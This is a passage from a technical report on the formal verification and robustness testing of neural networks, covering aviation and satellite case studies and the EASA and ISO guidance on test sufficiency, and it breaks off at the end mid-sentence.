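Le and Cao list 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness of between 2 and 10 points, none with a confidence interval. If seeds cause a standard deviation of 11.8 points, the difference between two networks trained by the same method has a standard deviation of nearly 17 points. Measuring the difference between two methods to within ±5 points would then take about 43 networks per method, or 11 if the standard deviation from seeds were 5.9 points. These figures may not apply to most of the 11 papers, which use training designed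 to make robustness provable. Le and Cao used ordinary training and did not measure whether seeds matter as much for the specialised methods.

A developer who intends to deploy one particular network can use the proofs for that network, which are valid whatever other seeds would have produced. Choosing the best of ten trained networks is also reasonable if the developer then measures its score on images that played no part in the choice. Retraining requires a new measurement, even with the same data and method, because the score does not carry over to the next version.

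### One corruption at a time

A score for small pixel changes is weak evidence of robustness to blur or bad weather, so researchers also use corruption benchmarks. ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time to make 75 altered versions of each picture. Combining two of its 15 main types would give another 2,625 versions, combining three would give 56,875, and all combinations together number about 470 billion.

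Arif and colleagues tried to predict the results for combinations of perturbations from simpler tests. Their five tasks included digits, traffic signs, objects in street scenes and pairs of questions. For the question pairs, they altered the wording instead of corrupting images. Three perturbations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, make 216 settings, of which 91 involve at most two perturbations. The researchers ran those 91, trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose answers are averaged) on the results, and predicted the accuracy for the other 125.

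If the perturbations acted independently, Arif and colleagues would expect a network with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate perturbations to score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three together. This rule is inaccurate when the network already makes mistakes on unaltered inputs. The network for street scenes scores 82.2% without any perturbation, so the rule would predict 0.822² = 67.6% under two harmless perturbations, although the true figure would still be 82.2%. Dividing the prediction by the original accuracy would correct this. The random forest avoids the problem because it learns from measured pairs.

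More than 90% of the forest's predictions, including those for settings it had trained on, were within 10 points of the measured accuracy. If all the larger errors fell on the 125 new settings, up to 17% of the predictions for those settings were off by more than 10 points. For the group of settings with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, the error in the predicted average accuracy reached 10.9 points on one task. A forest is weakest on these settings because it can only return averages of results in its training data. If three perturbations together do more damage than any measured pair, it will overestimate the accuracy.

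In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran every combination of four perturbations, 1,296 settings in all, and looked for those that lower accuracy the most while changing the input the least. For the 10,000 small photographs from TinyImageNet, the perturbations were speckle noise, frosted-glass blur, brightness and coarse pixels. The researchers kept only the settings on the Pareto front, which are those where no other setting does better on one of the two measures without doing worse on the other.

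The front contained 27 settings, and 18 or 23 of them combined two or more corruptions, depending on how the researchers measured similarity to the original. No single corruption, at any of the five severities, did as much damage as any of these combinations while leaving the pictures as close to the originals. A benchmark that applies one corruption at a time would miss all of these combinations.

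Combinations make up nearly all of the 1,296 settings, so they would probably make up most of the front anyway. Across the four tasks and two similarity measures per task, 19% of the single-perturbation settings were on the front, compared with 1.4% of the combinations. It is therefore sensible to start with single perturbations, but they leave out most of the worst trade-offs.

Neither study counts the pictures that are classified correctly under each corruption alone but misclassified when corruptions are combined. The accuracies alone give a minimum for that number. If accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate corruptions, at most 60% of the pictures fail under at least one of them. If accuracy under the combination is 30%, then 70% fail, so at least 10% are new failures. If it is 50.4%, there may be no new failures, because the 49.6% that fail could all have failed under a single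 corruption.

Some failures on combined perturbations may also not reflect a flaw in the network, because a dark, blurred and noisy picture can become unreadable. The similarity scores do not reliably identify such pictures. In the first of their two studies, Arif and colleagues found that some pictures were recognisable while others with the same score were not. A person still has to decide which combinations belong in the perturbation set.

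### Why more images may not help

Sampling error shrinks as a test set grows, but only if the images are a random sample of future inputs. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that for most image tasks, test sets are not random samples of this kind, and that adding more images does not fix this. People collect images from search engines or with their own cameras, which favours sunny days, convenient places and clearly framed objects. Goldman and Tsotsos cite work in which classifiers did much worse on new test sets collected by the same process as the originals.

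Their argument concerns ordinary accuracy, but it applies equally to the share of images that a verifier proves robust. Let N be the number of images that the network could receive, n the number in the test set, and σ² the variance of the results over all N images, which is at most 1/4 when each result is pass or fail. Let ρ be the correlation between an image's being in the test set and its passing the test. Then

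mean squared error = (average of ρ²) × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

In a random sample, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), so the factor N − 1 cancels and the mean squared error for small samples is σ²/n. If the choice of images favours easy ones, N no longer cancels. For example, if ρ² is 0.01 and the test set contains half of all possible images, the mean squared error is 0.0025, or an error of about 5 points, which is the same as for a random sample of only 100 images.

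Goldman and Tsotsos's conclusion that a tester would need half of all possible images to get within 5 points doesn't follow for realistic test sets. They give an upper limit on the average of ρ², which is about n/N when the test set is a tiny part of the whole. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, ρ can be at most about 0.000003, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible. At the upper limit, the formula allows an error of up to 50 points for any n, but this is the extreme case where the collector picks only images that the network gets right, or only ones it gets wrong.

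Suppose the collected images are easier than those the network receives in use, so the average score is 95% when the true robust share is 90%. The typical total error is then about 5.5 points with 100 images and 5.0 points with 10,000. The larger test set removes most of the sampling error but none of the bias, and its narrow margin of error may give false confidence. The size of the bias can't be calculated from the test set itself. Estimating it requires a random sample for comparison or good information about how people chose the images.

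Random samples are sometimes possible. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. Those images can serve as a random sample of its future X-rays if the patients and equipment change little. Applying the result to another hospital also requires assuming that its X-rays are similar. A fixed camera on a production line might allow the same approach, but a car that drives on new roads would not.

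### Checking each input when it arrives

Liu and colleagues propose verifying each input as it arrives, which avoids part of this problem because the proof needs neither a test set nor the undisturbed image. Suppose the received image differs from the undisturbed one by at most ε in every pixel. The undisturbed image then lies in the ball of radius ε around the received one. If the verifier proves that the network assigns the same class throughout this ball, the disturbance has not changed the network's answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

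This reasoning depends on distance being symmetric. It does not work for fog, because the fog blends start from a clear frame and a car in fog has no clear frame of the same scene.

Speed is a serious obstacle. Bosman and colleagues measured an average of 17 minutes per query on small MNIST networks, using one processor core. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, about 1/30,000 of that time. An incomplete verifier is much faster, but its bounds are looser, so it proves smaller radii and rejects more good inputs at the same threshold.

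Even with exact critical values, false alarms can be common. For the two MNIST networks whose ranking changed with the radius, a check with a threshold of 0.012 would reject none of the correctly classified training images for one network and 7% for the other. At 0.04, it would reject 51% and 34%, respectively. A threshold that suits one network can therefore make another nearly useless, and retraining may require a new threshold.

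A check's usefulness also depends on how many errors it catches. On one MNIST network, Liu and colleagues' check rejected 75% of the ordinary errors and 3% of the correct answers. If such a network is right on 98% of its inputs, out of 1,000 inputs the check rejects 15 of the 20 errors and about 29 of the 980 correct answers. The error rate among accepted inputs falls from 2% to about 0.5%, but about two thirds of the rejected answers are correct.

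These rates come from test images, so they may change once the system is in use, just as a robustness score may. Goldman and Tsotsos raise the same objection to detectors that reject unfamiliar images. They add that many systems cannot safely stop when they reject an input. A car on a motorway has to keep steering, whereas a program that sorts X-rays can pass a doubtful one to a doctor.

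## Case reports: stability checks on aircraft and satellite networks

Engineers in aviation and space have mostly verified their networks before use, checking inputs near data they already have. Several published cases concern maintenance, where a wrong output may lead to a badly timed repair.

### Remaining life of a bearing

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, has a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings so that ground crews can plan replacements. EASA and Collins used this network to try out formal methods on a real product in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which published its report in April 2023.

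The network takes readings from several sensors over a window of successive time steps and outputs one number. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released the trained models, test data and sample properties to the public. The benchmark has three convolutional networks of different sizes, and Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property for it:

- **Robustness** (stability, in the terms used here). Between 2 and 16 input values vary by up to 5% to 40%, and the estimate may change only a little: |f(x') − f(x)| ≤ τ for all x' in P(x).
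- **Monotonicity.** The readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must respond in the expected direction. For a reading that rises with wear, this would mean f(x') ≤ f(x) whenever x' ≥ x.
- **If-then.** If every reading lies in a given range, the estimate must lie in a given range too.

A monotonicity check can catch errors that a stability check misses, because an estimate can stay within its tolerance and still move the wrong way, such as by giving a more worn bearing a longer predicted life. When only two inputs vary, a tester could cover them densely without a verifier, but a grid of 11 values for each of 16 inputs takes 4.6 × 10¹⁶ runs.

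Collins needs these properties to hold for every input in the operating range, but no verifier can prove that for such a network. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced each global property with local ones at the test points. They combined bound calculations, which can prove a local property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. How much the replacement loses depends on how densely the test points cover the possible inputs, and they left that calculation to future work.

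In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), tools that settled individual Collins problems typically took 1 to 37 seconds, and the answers included both proofs and counterexamples. Since the organisers generate the local problems around randomly picked test points, the mix of answers doesn't measure how stable the estimator is in use. The benchmark was still part of the contest in 2026, but EASA and Collins Aerospace name scaling to high-dimensional models as the main remaining work.

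### Stress in an aircraft structure

Airbus wants to schedule each aircraft's maintenance according to the loads it has experienced. Simulating the resulting stresses takes too much computation for routine use, so a neural network, called a surrogate, replaces the simulation. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, verified prototypes of this network with 216 loads as inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units, and 81 stresses as outputs.

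The property lets every load vary by up to 5% of its own value:

|x'ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ 0.05 · |xⱼ| for every load j

For every such x', each output i must then satisfy

|fᵢ(x') − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10
|fᵢ(x') − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 · |fᵢ(x)| otherwise

Airbus calls this the "bow tie", after the shape of the permitted region on a graph. A test point counts as stable only if all 81 outputs pass.

Ducoffe and colleagues checked 1,000 test points with the same distribution as the training data. A network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) was stable at 558 points and unstable at 442. Another, trained for 500 epochs, was stable at 552 and unstable at 448. The checks left no point undecided and took 17 seconds for the 2-epoch network and 320 seconds for the 500-epoch network on a laptop-class processor.

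Some of the nearly 45% failure rate may come from the requirement rather than the network. Suppose the true stress is a weighted sum of the loads, as it nearly is in a structure that responds linearly, and two loads contribute +30 and −10. The stress is 20, so the bow tie allows a change of 1. Changing both loads by 5% in the unfavourable direction makes the contributions +31.5 and −9.5, which raises the stress by 2. A network that reproduced the physics perfectly would therefore fail at this point. The same can happen at larger outputs when loads partly cancel, because the input noise scales with each load separately while the tolerance scales with their sum.

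The tolerance also drops sharply near an output of 10. An output of 9.9 may change by 1, but an output of 10.1 may change by only 0.505, and the tolerance doesn't return to 1 until the output reaches 20. This drop may explain why Ducoffe and colleagues found counterexamples mostly at outputs above 10. They suggest examining whether looser limits would be acceptable.

Counting a point as unstable when any one of 81 outputs fails also raises the figure. If each output failed independently at 0.7% of the points, 43% of the points would have at least one failing output. The real failures are more concentrated. Ducoffe's follow-up slides from November 2024, *Robustness Verification*, report that most outputs are naturally robust and that about 40% of them cause the problems. Longer training hadn't helped, so Airbus began to train for stability directly. One approach adds attacked inputs to the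 training data, and another includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective. Bound-based training, with separate networks for five of the problem outputs, lowered the attacks' success rate by 5 to 10% compared with the earlier models.

### Attack first, then prove

Before adopting formal methods, Airbus checked stability by testing random perturbations around each point. With 216 loads, the perturbation set has about 10⁶⁵ corners, so sampling could cover very little of it. The newer method runs three tools in sequence, each only on the points that the previous tools left undecided.

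An attack comes first and uses the network's gradients to push each output beyond its limit. CROWN then tries to prove stability at the points that the attack failed to break, and an exact mixed-integer solver takes whatever remains. The table shows how many of the 1,000 points remained after each stage:

| Stage | 2-epoch network | Still undecided | Seconds | 500-epoch network | Still undecided | Seconds |
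|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 falsified | 55.8% | 10.7 | 448 falsified | 55.2% | 11.5 |
| CROWN | 554 proved | 0.4% | 2.0 | 529 proved | 2.3% | 1.9 |
| Exact solver | 4 proved | 0% | 3.9 | 23 proved | 0% | 307 |

The exact solver alone gave the same verdicts as the sequence on all 1,000 points, but took 267 seconds for the 2-epoch network and 1,091 seconds for the 500-epoch one. The sequence was 16 times as fast on the first network and 3.4 times as fast on the second. Using the sequence doesn't change any verdict, provided the tools are sound.

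The attack and CROWN each save the exact solver a different kind of work. Without the attack, the sequence took 267 seconds on the 2-epoch network, no faster than the exact solver alone, because the solver had to find all the counterexamples itself. Without CROWN, the sequence took 580 seconds instead of 320 on the 500-epoch network. Running CROWN before the attack would leave the solver with the same points. It might save a few seconds, since CROWN needed only about 3 seconds for all 1,000 points, but the last 23 points took 96% of the time on the 500-epoch network.

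In these networks the attack found every instability, and all 27 points that reached the exact solver were stable. A team using only the attack would have been right to treat the remaining points as stable, but could not have proved it. The attack may miss instabilities in other networks. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that as they make the networks more stable, counterexamples will become harder to find and verification will take longer, so more points would reach the slowest stage.

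### Objects on a runway

Airbus is also developing a classifier to help pilots notice obstacles while taxiing. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, verified a prototype with about 8,000 ReLU units. It classifies each 32 × 32-pixel greyscale image as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The images come from cameras on aircraft in operation. It classified 1,145 of the 1,342 test images correctly.

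The property is local robustness for three perturbation sets:

- noise: |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i
- brightness: x'ᵢ = xᵢ + b, with |b| ≤ β
- contrast: x'ᵢ = μ + c · (xᵢ − μ), with |c − 1| ≤ γ and μ = 0.2585

As in the fog study, an extra input layer turns brightness or contrast into a single number, which the verifier Marabou can treat as an ordinary input. The researchers allowed 22,500 seconds (just over six hours) per query and 80 hours per image. For noise and brightness, they excluded 48 images whose analysis timed out.

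| Perturbation | Images | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 1,145 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

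Almost every image has either a proof of robustness or a counterexample for brightness and contrast, because each adds only one dimension. Noise adds 1,024 dimensions, and at ε = 0.05 nearly half the images have neither. The share of images robust to this noise could therefore be from 21% to 70%. Elboher and colleagues plot only the 21%, which makes the network look more fragile than they showed it to be.

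They conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to the other two perturbations, and find this somewhat reassuring because changes in light are harder to predict than camera noise. Part of the difference follows from how the perturbation sets are defined. Every brightness shift of up to 0.05 is also in the noise ball with ε = 0.05, so no network can do worse on brightness than on noise of the same size. The gap is still large, since 87% of the images withstand brightness shifts of up to 0.5.

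Random noise is much milder than the worst case, so the noise results don't predict how the network would perform with a noisy camera. The researchers also shrank the original 224 × 224-pixel images. If the software averages each block of 49 pixels, this reduces independent noise by a factor of seven before it reaches the network.

Results were worse for noise and brightness shifts combined than for either alone. With noise of 0.05 and brightness shifts of up to 0.4, Marabou proved only 69 images robust and found counterexamples for 533. At most 434 images had a known counterexample under noise alone or brightness shifts alone. At least 99 images therefore have known counterexamples only under the combination, although some of these may also have counterexamples under noise alone that the verifier didn't find in time.

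Elboher and colleagues saved time differently from the attack-first sequence. As in the search for critical radii, a proof also covers weaker perturbations, and a counterexample also settles stronger ones. They applied this to a grid of noise and brightness limits, where the border between proved and falsified cells forms a staircase. The algorithm starts at the highest noise limit and the smallest brightness limit, lowers the noise limit after each counterexample, and raises the brightness limit after each proof. It needs about as many queries as the staircase has steps, instead of one for every cell. The algorithm deduced 59% of the noise and brightness results without querying those cells, and binary search deduced 62% of the contrast results.

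Marabou would combine well with a gradient attack. At ε = 0.1, Marabou took an average of 51 seconds to find each of 829 counterexamples, nearly 12 hours in all. A gradient attack would probably have found most of them within minutes, and it might also have found counterexamples for some of the images Marabou left undecided.

### Faults in a satellite's reaction wheels

A reaction wheel is a spinning disk that turns a satellite, and nobody can repair one in orbit. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) verified part of a reaction-wheel fault detector from the electronics company Thales and the Swedish university KTH. The detector uses the wheel's spin rate and friction to recognise four kinds of fault, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

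Ordinary software first turns the measurements into two histograms of sudden changes in friction. One small network examines one histogram for fault C and another examines the other for fault D, each with a single hidden layer of 10 units. Simple thresholds handle faults A and B. For a series of measurements s, a perturbation t and a strength ε, the property is

for all x in P(s): Class(x) = Class(s)

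where P(s) contains every version of s that t can produce at strength ε.

Marabou can't analyse the software that makes the histograms, so the researchers approximated its effect. They perturbed each series 10 times, computed the 10 histograms, and recorded the lowest value uₖ and highest value vₖ in each bin k. Marabou then had to prove that the network gives the original class to every histogram h with

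uₖ ≤ hₖ ≤ vₖ for every bin k

This envelope can leave out histograms that the perturbation produces. For random noise, the chance that an eleventh histogram falls outside the range of the first ten in a given bin is up to 2/11, or about 18%. The envelope can also contain histograms that no perturbation would produce, because it lets every bin vary separately. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that an envelope built from 100 perturbations was only about 2% wider than one built from 10, which suggests that the omissions are small.

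The stated property is also impossible to satisfy for Gaussian noise. The noise has no maximum size, so P(s) is unbounded, and a large enough disturbance would change the class of any series. Only a probabilistic claim makes sense for Gaussian noise, and the proofs for the envelope don't provide a probability.

The researchers checked correctly classified series with faults C and D, plus 300 series without C and 300 without D. The networks were small enough for Marabou to decide every envelope. The study plots the proved shares for each class and perturbation strength but gives no run times. Changing the signal's amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected the classification, but removing up to half of the measurements made little difference for most classes. The networks did better when the researchers counted only missed faults and false alarms, ignoring confusion between urgency levels.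 The exception was strong Poisson noise, under which the share of series with a possible missed fault reached 100%.

Unlike for the runway images, a proof at one strength doesn't automatically cover weaker perturbations here. For amplitude changes, the researchers built the envelope from strengths between about half of ε and ε, so it may leave out histograms from smaller changes.

Longuet and colleagues also proved something that doesn't depend on any particular series. For the highest urgency of fault C, they found an upper limit for each bin and a condition on a weighted sum,

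2.56 ≤ 1·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 3·h₃ + … ≤ 4.29

such that the network assigns this class to every histogram that satisfies both. All the correctly classified histograms of that class in their data did. They found similar conditions for the lowest urgency of fault C, which excluded 11% of its histograms, and for the absence of fault C, which excluded 1.3%. They found none for the middle urgency or for any level of fault D.

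These regions could also be used to check inputs in orbit, because comparing a new histogram with a few limits takes hardly any computation, unlike running a verifier on each input as it arrives. The network is guaranteed to assign the region's class to any histogram inside it, but that class can still be wrong if the software that produced the histogram made a mistake.

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu warns drones about approaching aircraft and advises them which way to turn. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the 45 networks that stand in for its lookup tables. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories, and the lowest score determines the advisory. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes the 186 contest problems mentioned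 earlier.

These properties have the form

for all x in a stated region of encounters: the advisory at x satisfies a stated condition

so a proof covers a whole region of flight situations, whether or not anyone has test data there. Cofer gives examples from a separate collision-avoidance network built by Boeing. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that flies in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also found a case in which the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A stability check could easily miss that fault, because a network that consistently fails to turn is perfectly stable.

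Stability is also the wrong requirement near points where the advice should change, for example from left to right as an intruder crosses the aircraft's nose. For ACAS Xu, agreement with the lookup tables is a better standard, because the tables give the right answer. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year project for EASA, sets complete agreement as the goal for this system. The consortium (Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis) chose ACAS Xu as one of three test cases, along with transcribing air traffic control speech and spotting damage on aircraft. One of the project's three tasks was to evaluate ways of checking that a model's performance stays stable when the data are corrupted or naturally noisy, and the ForMuLA work contributed to that task.

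A tester can check agreement with a table by running the network on every entry. Five inputs with 40 values each make about 102 million entries, which a computer can handle. The network could still do anything between entries. For simple systems, Cofer suggests rounding each input to a value that the developers have already used. The network then never receives an untested input, so the finite test set is complete. However, two similar encounters may get different advice if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

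Formal methods haven't yet replaced such enumeration. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have used them to prove selected properties of collision-avoidance networks, but no one has used them to check for full agreement across a complete grid of inputs.

Proofs over stated regions are also spreading to camera-based systems. The 2026 contest includes a controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its developers joined it to an image generator, so the verifier's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The property requires the output to stay close to a linear formula throughout each region. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, as with the generated lane images described earlier.

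### Which networks reach a verifier

Engineers chose or simplified all of these networks so that a verifier could handle them. The satellite networks have 10 hidden units each, the ACAS Xu networks 300, the stress network 330 and the runway classifier about 8,000. Cofer, who works at Collins, expects that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs can meet demanding safety objectives, but that complex networks, such as those that process camera images, can't yet. The high shares that verifiers decided in these studies are therefore no basis for predicting how much they would decide on a larger vision system. Even in the runway study, the verifier left half the images undecided when every pixel could vary.

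The proofs also leave out the software that prepares the network's input. In the satellite case, they start from histograms that software has already produced. In the runway case, they start from an image that other software has already cropped and shrunk, with the object in the centre. An error in either step could change the network's answer without contradicting any proof.

The stress and runway checks also cover only balls around existing data, or lines along which brightness and contrast change. Ducoffe and colleagues say that their method doesn't prove stability over the whole input domain. If their 1,000 points are a random sample of future loads, the share found stable has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

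None of the studies reports failures in service, and Airbus describes its stress and runway networks as prototypes. It is therefore unknown whether the networks make fewer errors in practice on inputs with a stability proof than on inputs without one. For the stress network, engineers could find out by recording the verification result for each load case during a trial and later comparing the predicted stresses with measurements from the same aircraft.

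## What aviation and ISO documents ask for, and when they call a test set sufficient

Before an aircraft network can go into service, its developer has to convince a certification authority that the tests and proofs are enough. In Europe that authority is EASA, which was still writing its rules on AI in September 2026. Developers have a mixture of law, guidance and drafts to work from:

| Document | Status |
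|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Law, in force since 1 August 2024, with duties phased in |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (10 November 2025) | Proposed specifications |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (3 June 2026) | Draft, open for comments until 12 August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on formal methods | Published voluntary standard |
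| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (8 December 2025), on statistical methods | Draft standard |

Of these, only the AI Act is law. It affects aviation through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation (EASA, 2026). EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

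EASA writes that Issue 02 of the concept paper isn't "definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, also name Issue 02 as the basis for the new rules. According to EASA (2026), the proposed Issue 03 widens the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present.

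EASA also expects to draw on industry standards. When Issue 02 appeared, a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was still drafting one of them, planned as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

### Stability and robustness in EASA's guidance

Issue 02 consists largely of numbered objectives, which state what a developer should show. Many come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of showing it that EASA expects to accept. Three of the objectives separate properties that researchers often call by one name:

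| Objective | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | The training | Replaced or mislabelled training examples, a different random start |
| LM-12, stability of the trained model | The input in normal use | Sensor noise |
| LM-13, robustness of the trained model | The conditions | Snow, fog, inputs from outside the ODD, adversarial inputs |

LM-11 is about whether repeated training gives similar networks. By that standard, the training of Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks was stable in accuracy but not in certified robustness.

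LM-12 is closest to local stability as defined at the start, but EASA gives no formula or tolerance. Under another objective, LM-02, developers choose the metrics and acceptable levels themselves, and perturbation sizes should be representative of the ODD. A proof for pixel changes of 2/255 is therefore useful evidence only if the camera's noise stays within that limit. The checks should cover the whole ODD, including ordinary cases and unusual ones near its edges.

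For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they seem "limited to local evaluations". It gives the example of using an exact solver to find adversarial inputs, adding them to the data and retraining the network. This uses the solver only to attack the network, and the retraining invalidates any earlier proofs.

EASA asks developers to check stability and robustness again on the software that will run on the aircraft (IMP-09 and IMP-10). It also asks them to assess differences in hardware and mathematical libraries, which cause the rounding errors described earlier. Moving an approved network to another airport or processor means repeating both checks.

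### Four properties in the ISO standards

The 24029 series divides robustness into stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. ISO uses the first two words differently from most of the research literature and from EASA:

| Property | Term used here | ISO's term |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays the same under the perturbation | Local robustness (for a predicted class) | Stability |
| The output stays within a certain range | Local stability | Sensitivity |

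Under ISO's definition, a steering network is unstable if fog changes its output by a thousandth of a degree. EASA would treat the same test as evidence of robustness, because fog is an adverse condition. A certificate that uses the term "stable" therefore needs to cite the document that defines it. Part of the MLEAP project's work was to align the definitions, according to slides in EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023).

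Relevance concerns which parts of an input influence the network's answer and whether a person finds that influence acceptable. For example, an assessor might check whether a runway detector responds to the runway or to the grass beside it. ISO warns that such judgements are subjective and apply to one input at a time.

Reachability concerns whether the successive outputs of a network that controls a system can lead that system into a particular set of states, such as a collision. Sampling is difficult here because the number of possible output sequences grows so quickly. A network that chooses one of five advisories each second has about 95 trillion possible sequences in 20 seconds. ISO recommends statistical methods for this property only when the output space is small enough.

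ISO documents define robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do. Wang and colleagues trace this wording through several of the documents, which differ on whether robustness is part of reliability or includes it. The 2025 draft makes the definition usable by requiring assessors to state the domain in which the system should work and which kind of unusual conditions they are examining. It gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, where background noise tests robustness inside the domain and Austrian German tests it outside.

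### Thresholds without numbers

The draft on statistical methods requires assessors to choose a threshold before the assessment and to justify it. It gives no values, which is reasonable for a standard that covers both speech recognisers and aircraft, but its rules for applying the threshold are a bigger problem.

One rule accepts a network if its accuracy drops by less than a set threshold when the inputs are altered. The rule needs a separate accuracy requirement, because it can accept a poor network and reject a much better one. With a threshold of three percentage points, a network that is right 60% of the time on both normal and altered inputs passes, while one that falls from 99% to 95% fails.

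Under another rule, the network passes if its *measured* failure rate is below the threshold, so ten tests without a failure would satisfy any threshold above zero. An assessor should instead compare the threshold with an upper confidence limit on the true failure rate, such as the zero-failure bound.

Some scores, such as CLEVER, estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example from sampled slopes. ISO recommends these scores only for comparing networks, not for judging a single network. It also calls statistical methods "not sound", meaning that they can't guarantee the absence of failures.

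The draft says that test data should be complete and representative, and that the domain shall be "covered as much as possible". Assessors must consider each kind of perturbation separately where they can, and also test meaningful combinations. They may divide the domain into regions and apply a threshold to each. But "as much as possible" doesn't define when testing is sufficient, because it depends on the assessor's budget as much as on the risk.

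### When EASA considers a test set sufficient

EASA's main rule on sufficiency, in the means of compliance for objective DM-08, is that the test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA doesn't say what level is necessary. It expects developers to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) also notes that EASA leaves the tools and processes open.

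One method EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into boxes by splitting the range of each operating parameter into intervals, then count the data points in each box. EASA sets no minimum count and lets the developer choose the size of the boxes.

A second rule, LM-16, concerns the end of verification. Performance tests should cover all pairs of ODD parameters, while stability checks should cover the whole ODD. Pairs take far fewer tests than full combinations, as with the compressed digits, but they can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the conditions are fog, low sun and a wet runway:

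| Test | Fog | Low sun | Wet runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

These four tests include every combination of any two conditions, but never all three together.

Completeness and representativeness also conflict. A complete set has data everywhere in the ODD, while a representative one has data in proportion to how often each condition occurs in operation. If a combination of conditions occurs once in a million flights, a representative sample needs about three million flights to have a 95% chance of including it. A tester who deliberately adds that case makes the set more complete but less representative.

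EASA suggests plotting the data in two or three dimensions, treating clusters as a possible sign of incompleteness, and either thinning them out or adding data elsewhere. But a representative data set should have clusters around the conditions in which the system will operate most often, and the guidance doesn't resolve this conflict. Developers can avoid it by keeping a random sample for estimating performance and a separate collection for filling gaps.

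EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform in use than in development (LM-04). The classical formula for this, which the concept paper reproduces, is

gap < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the limit is wrong, and d measures how flexible the type of model is. For d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.55. A network with no errors in training could then be wrong more than half the time. Bringing the limit down to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks, and points to limits calculated from the test data instead. Those don't depend on d, but they need a large test set, and they describe future use only if the test set is a fair sample of it.

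A sufficient test set can also become insufficient if developers respond to poor results by changing the data or the training. They have then used the test set to improve the network, so testing on it again may not give an independent result. EASA warns that they may need a new test set.

### A test in every bin

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, try to turn DM-08 into a number. They work at the German Aerospace Center and describe EASA's requirement as a mandate to prove that the ODD has no critical gaps. That is stricter than the wording of the guidance, but it gives them a clear target. Their method has five steps:

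1. Group related parameters where possible. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation can become one parameter.
2. Find out which parameters depend on one another, from physics or from data.
3. Remove combinations that can't occur or don't matter for safety.
4. Divide the range of each remaining parameter into bins, with smaller bins where the parameter matters more.
5. Check whether every remaining combination of bins contains at least one scenario that someone has run.

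The result is a single ratio:

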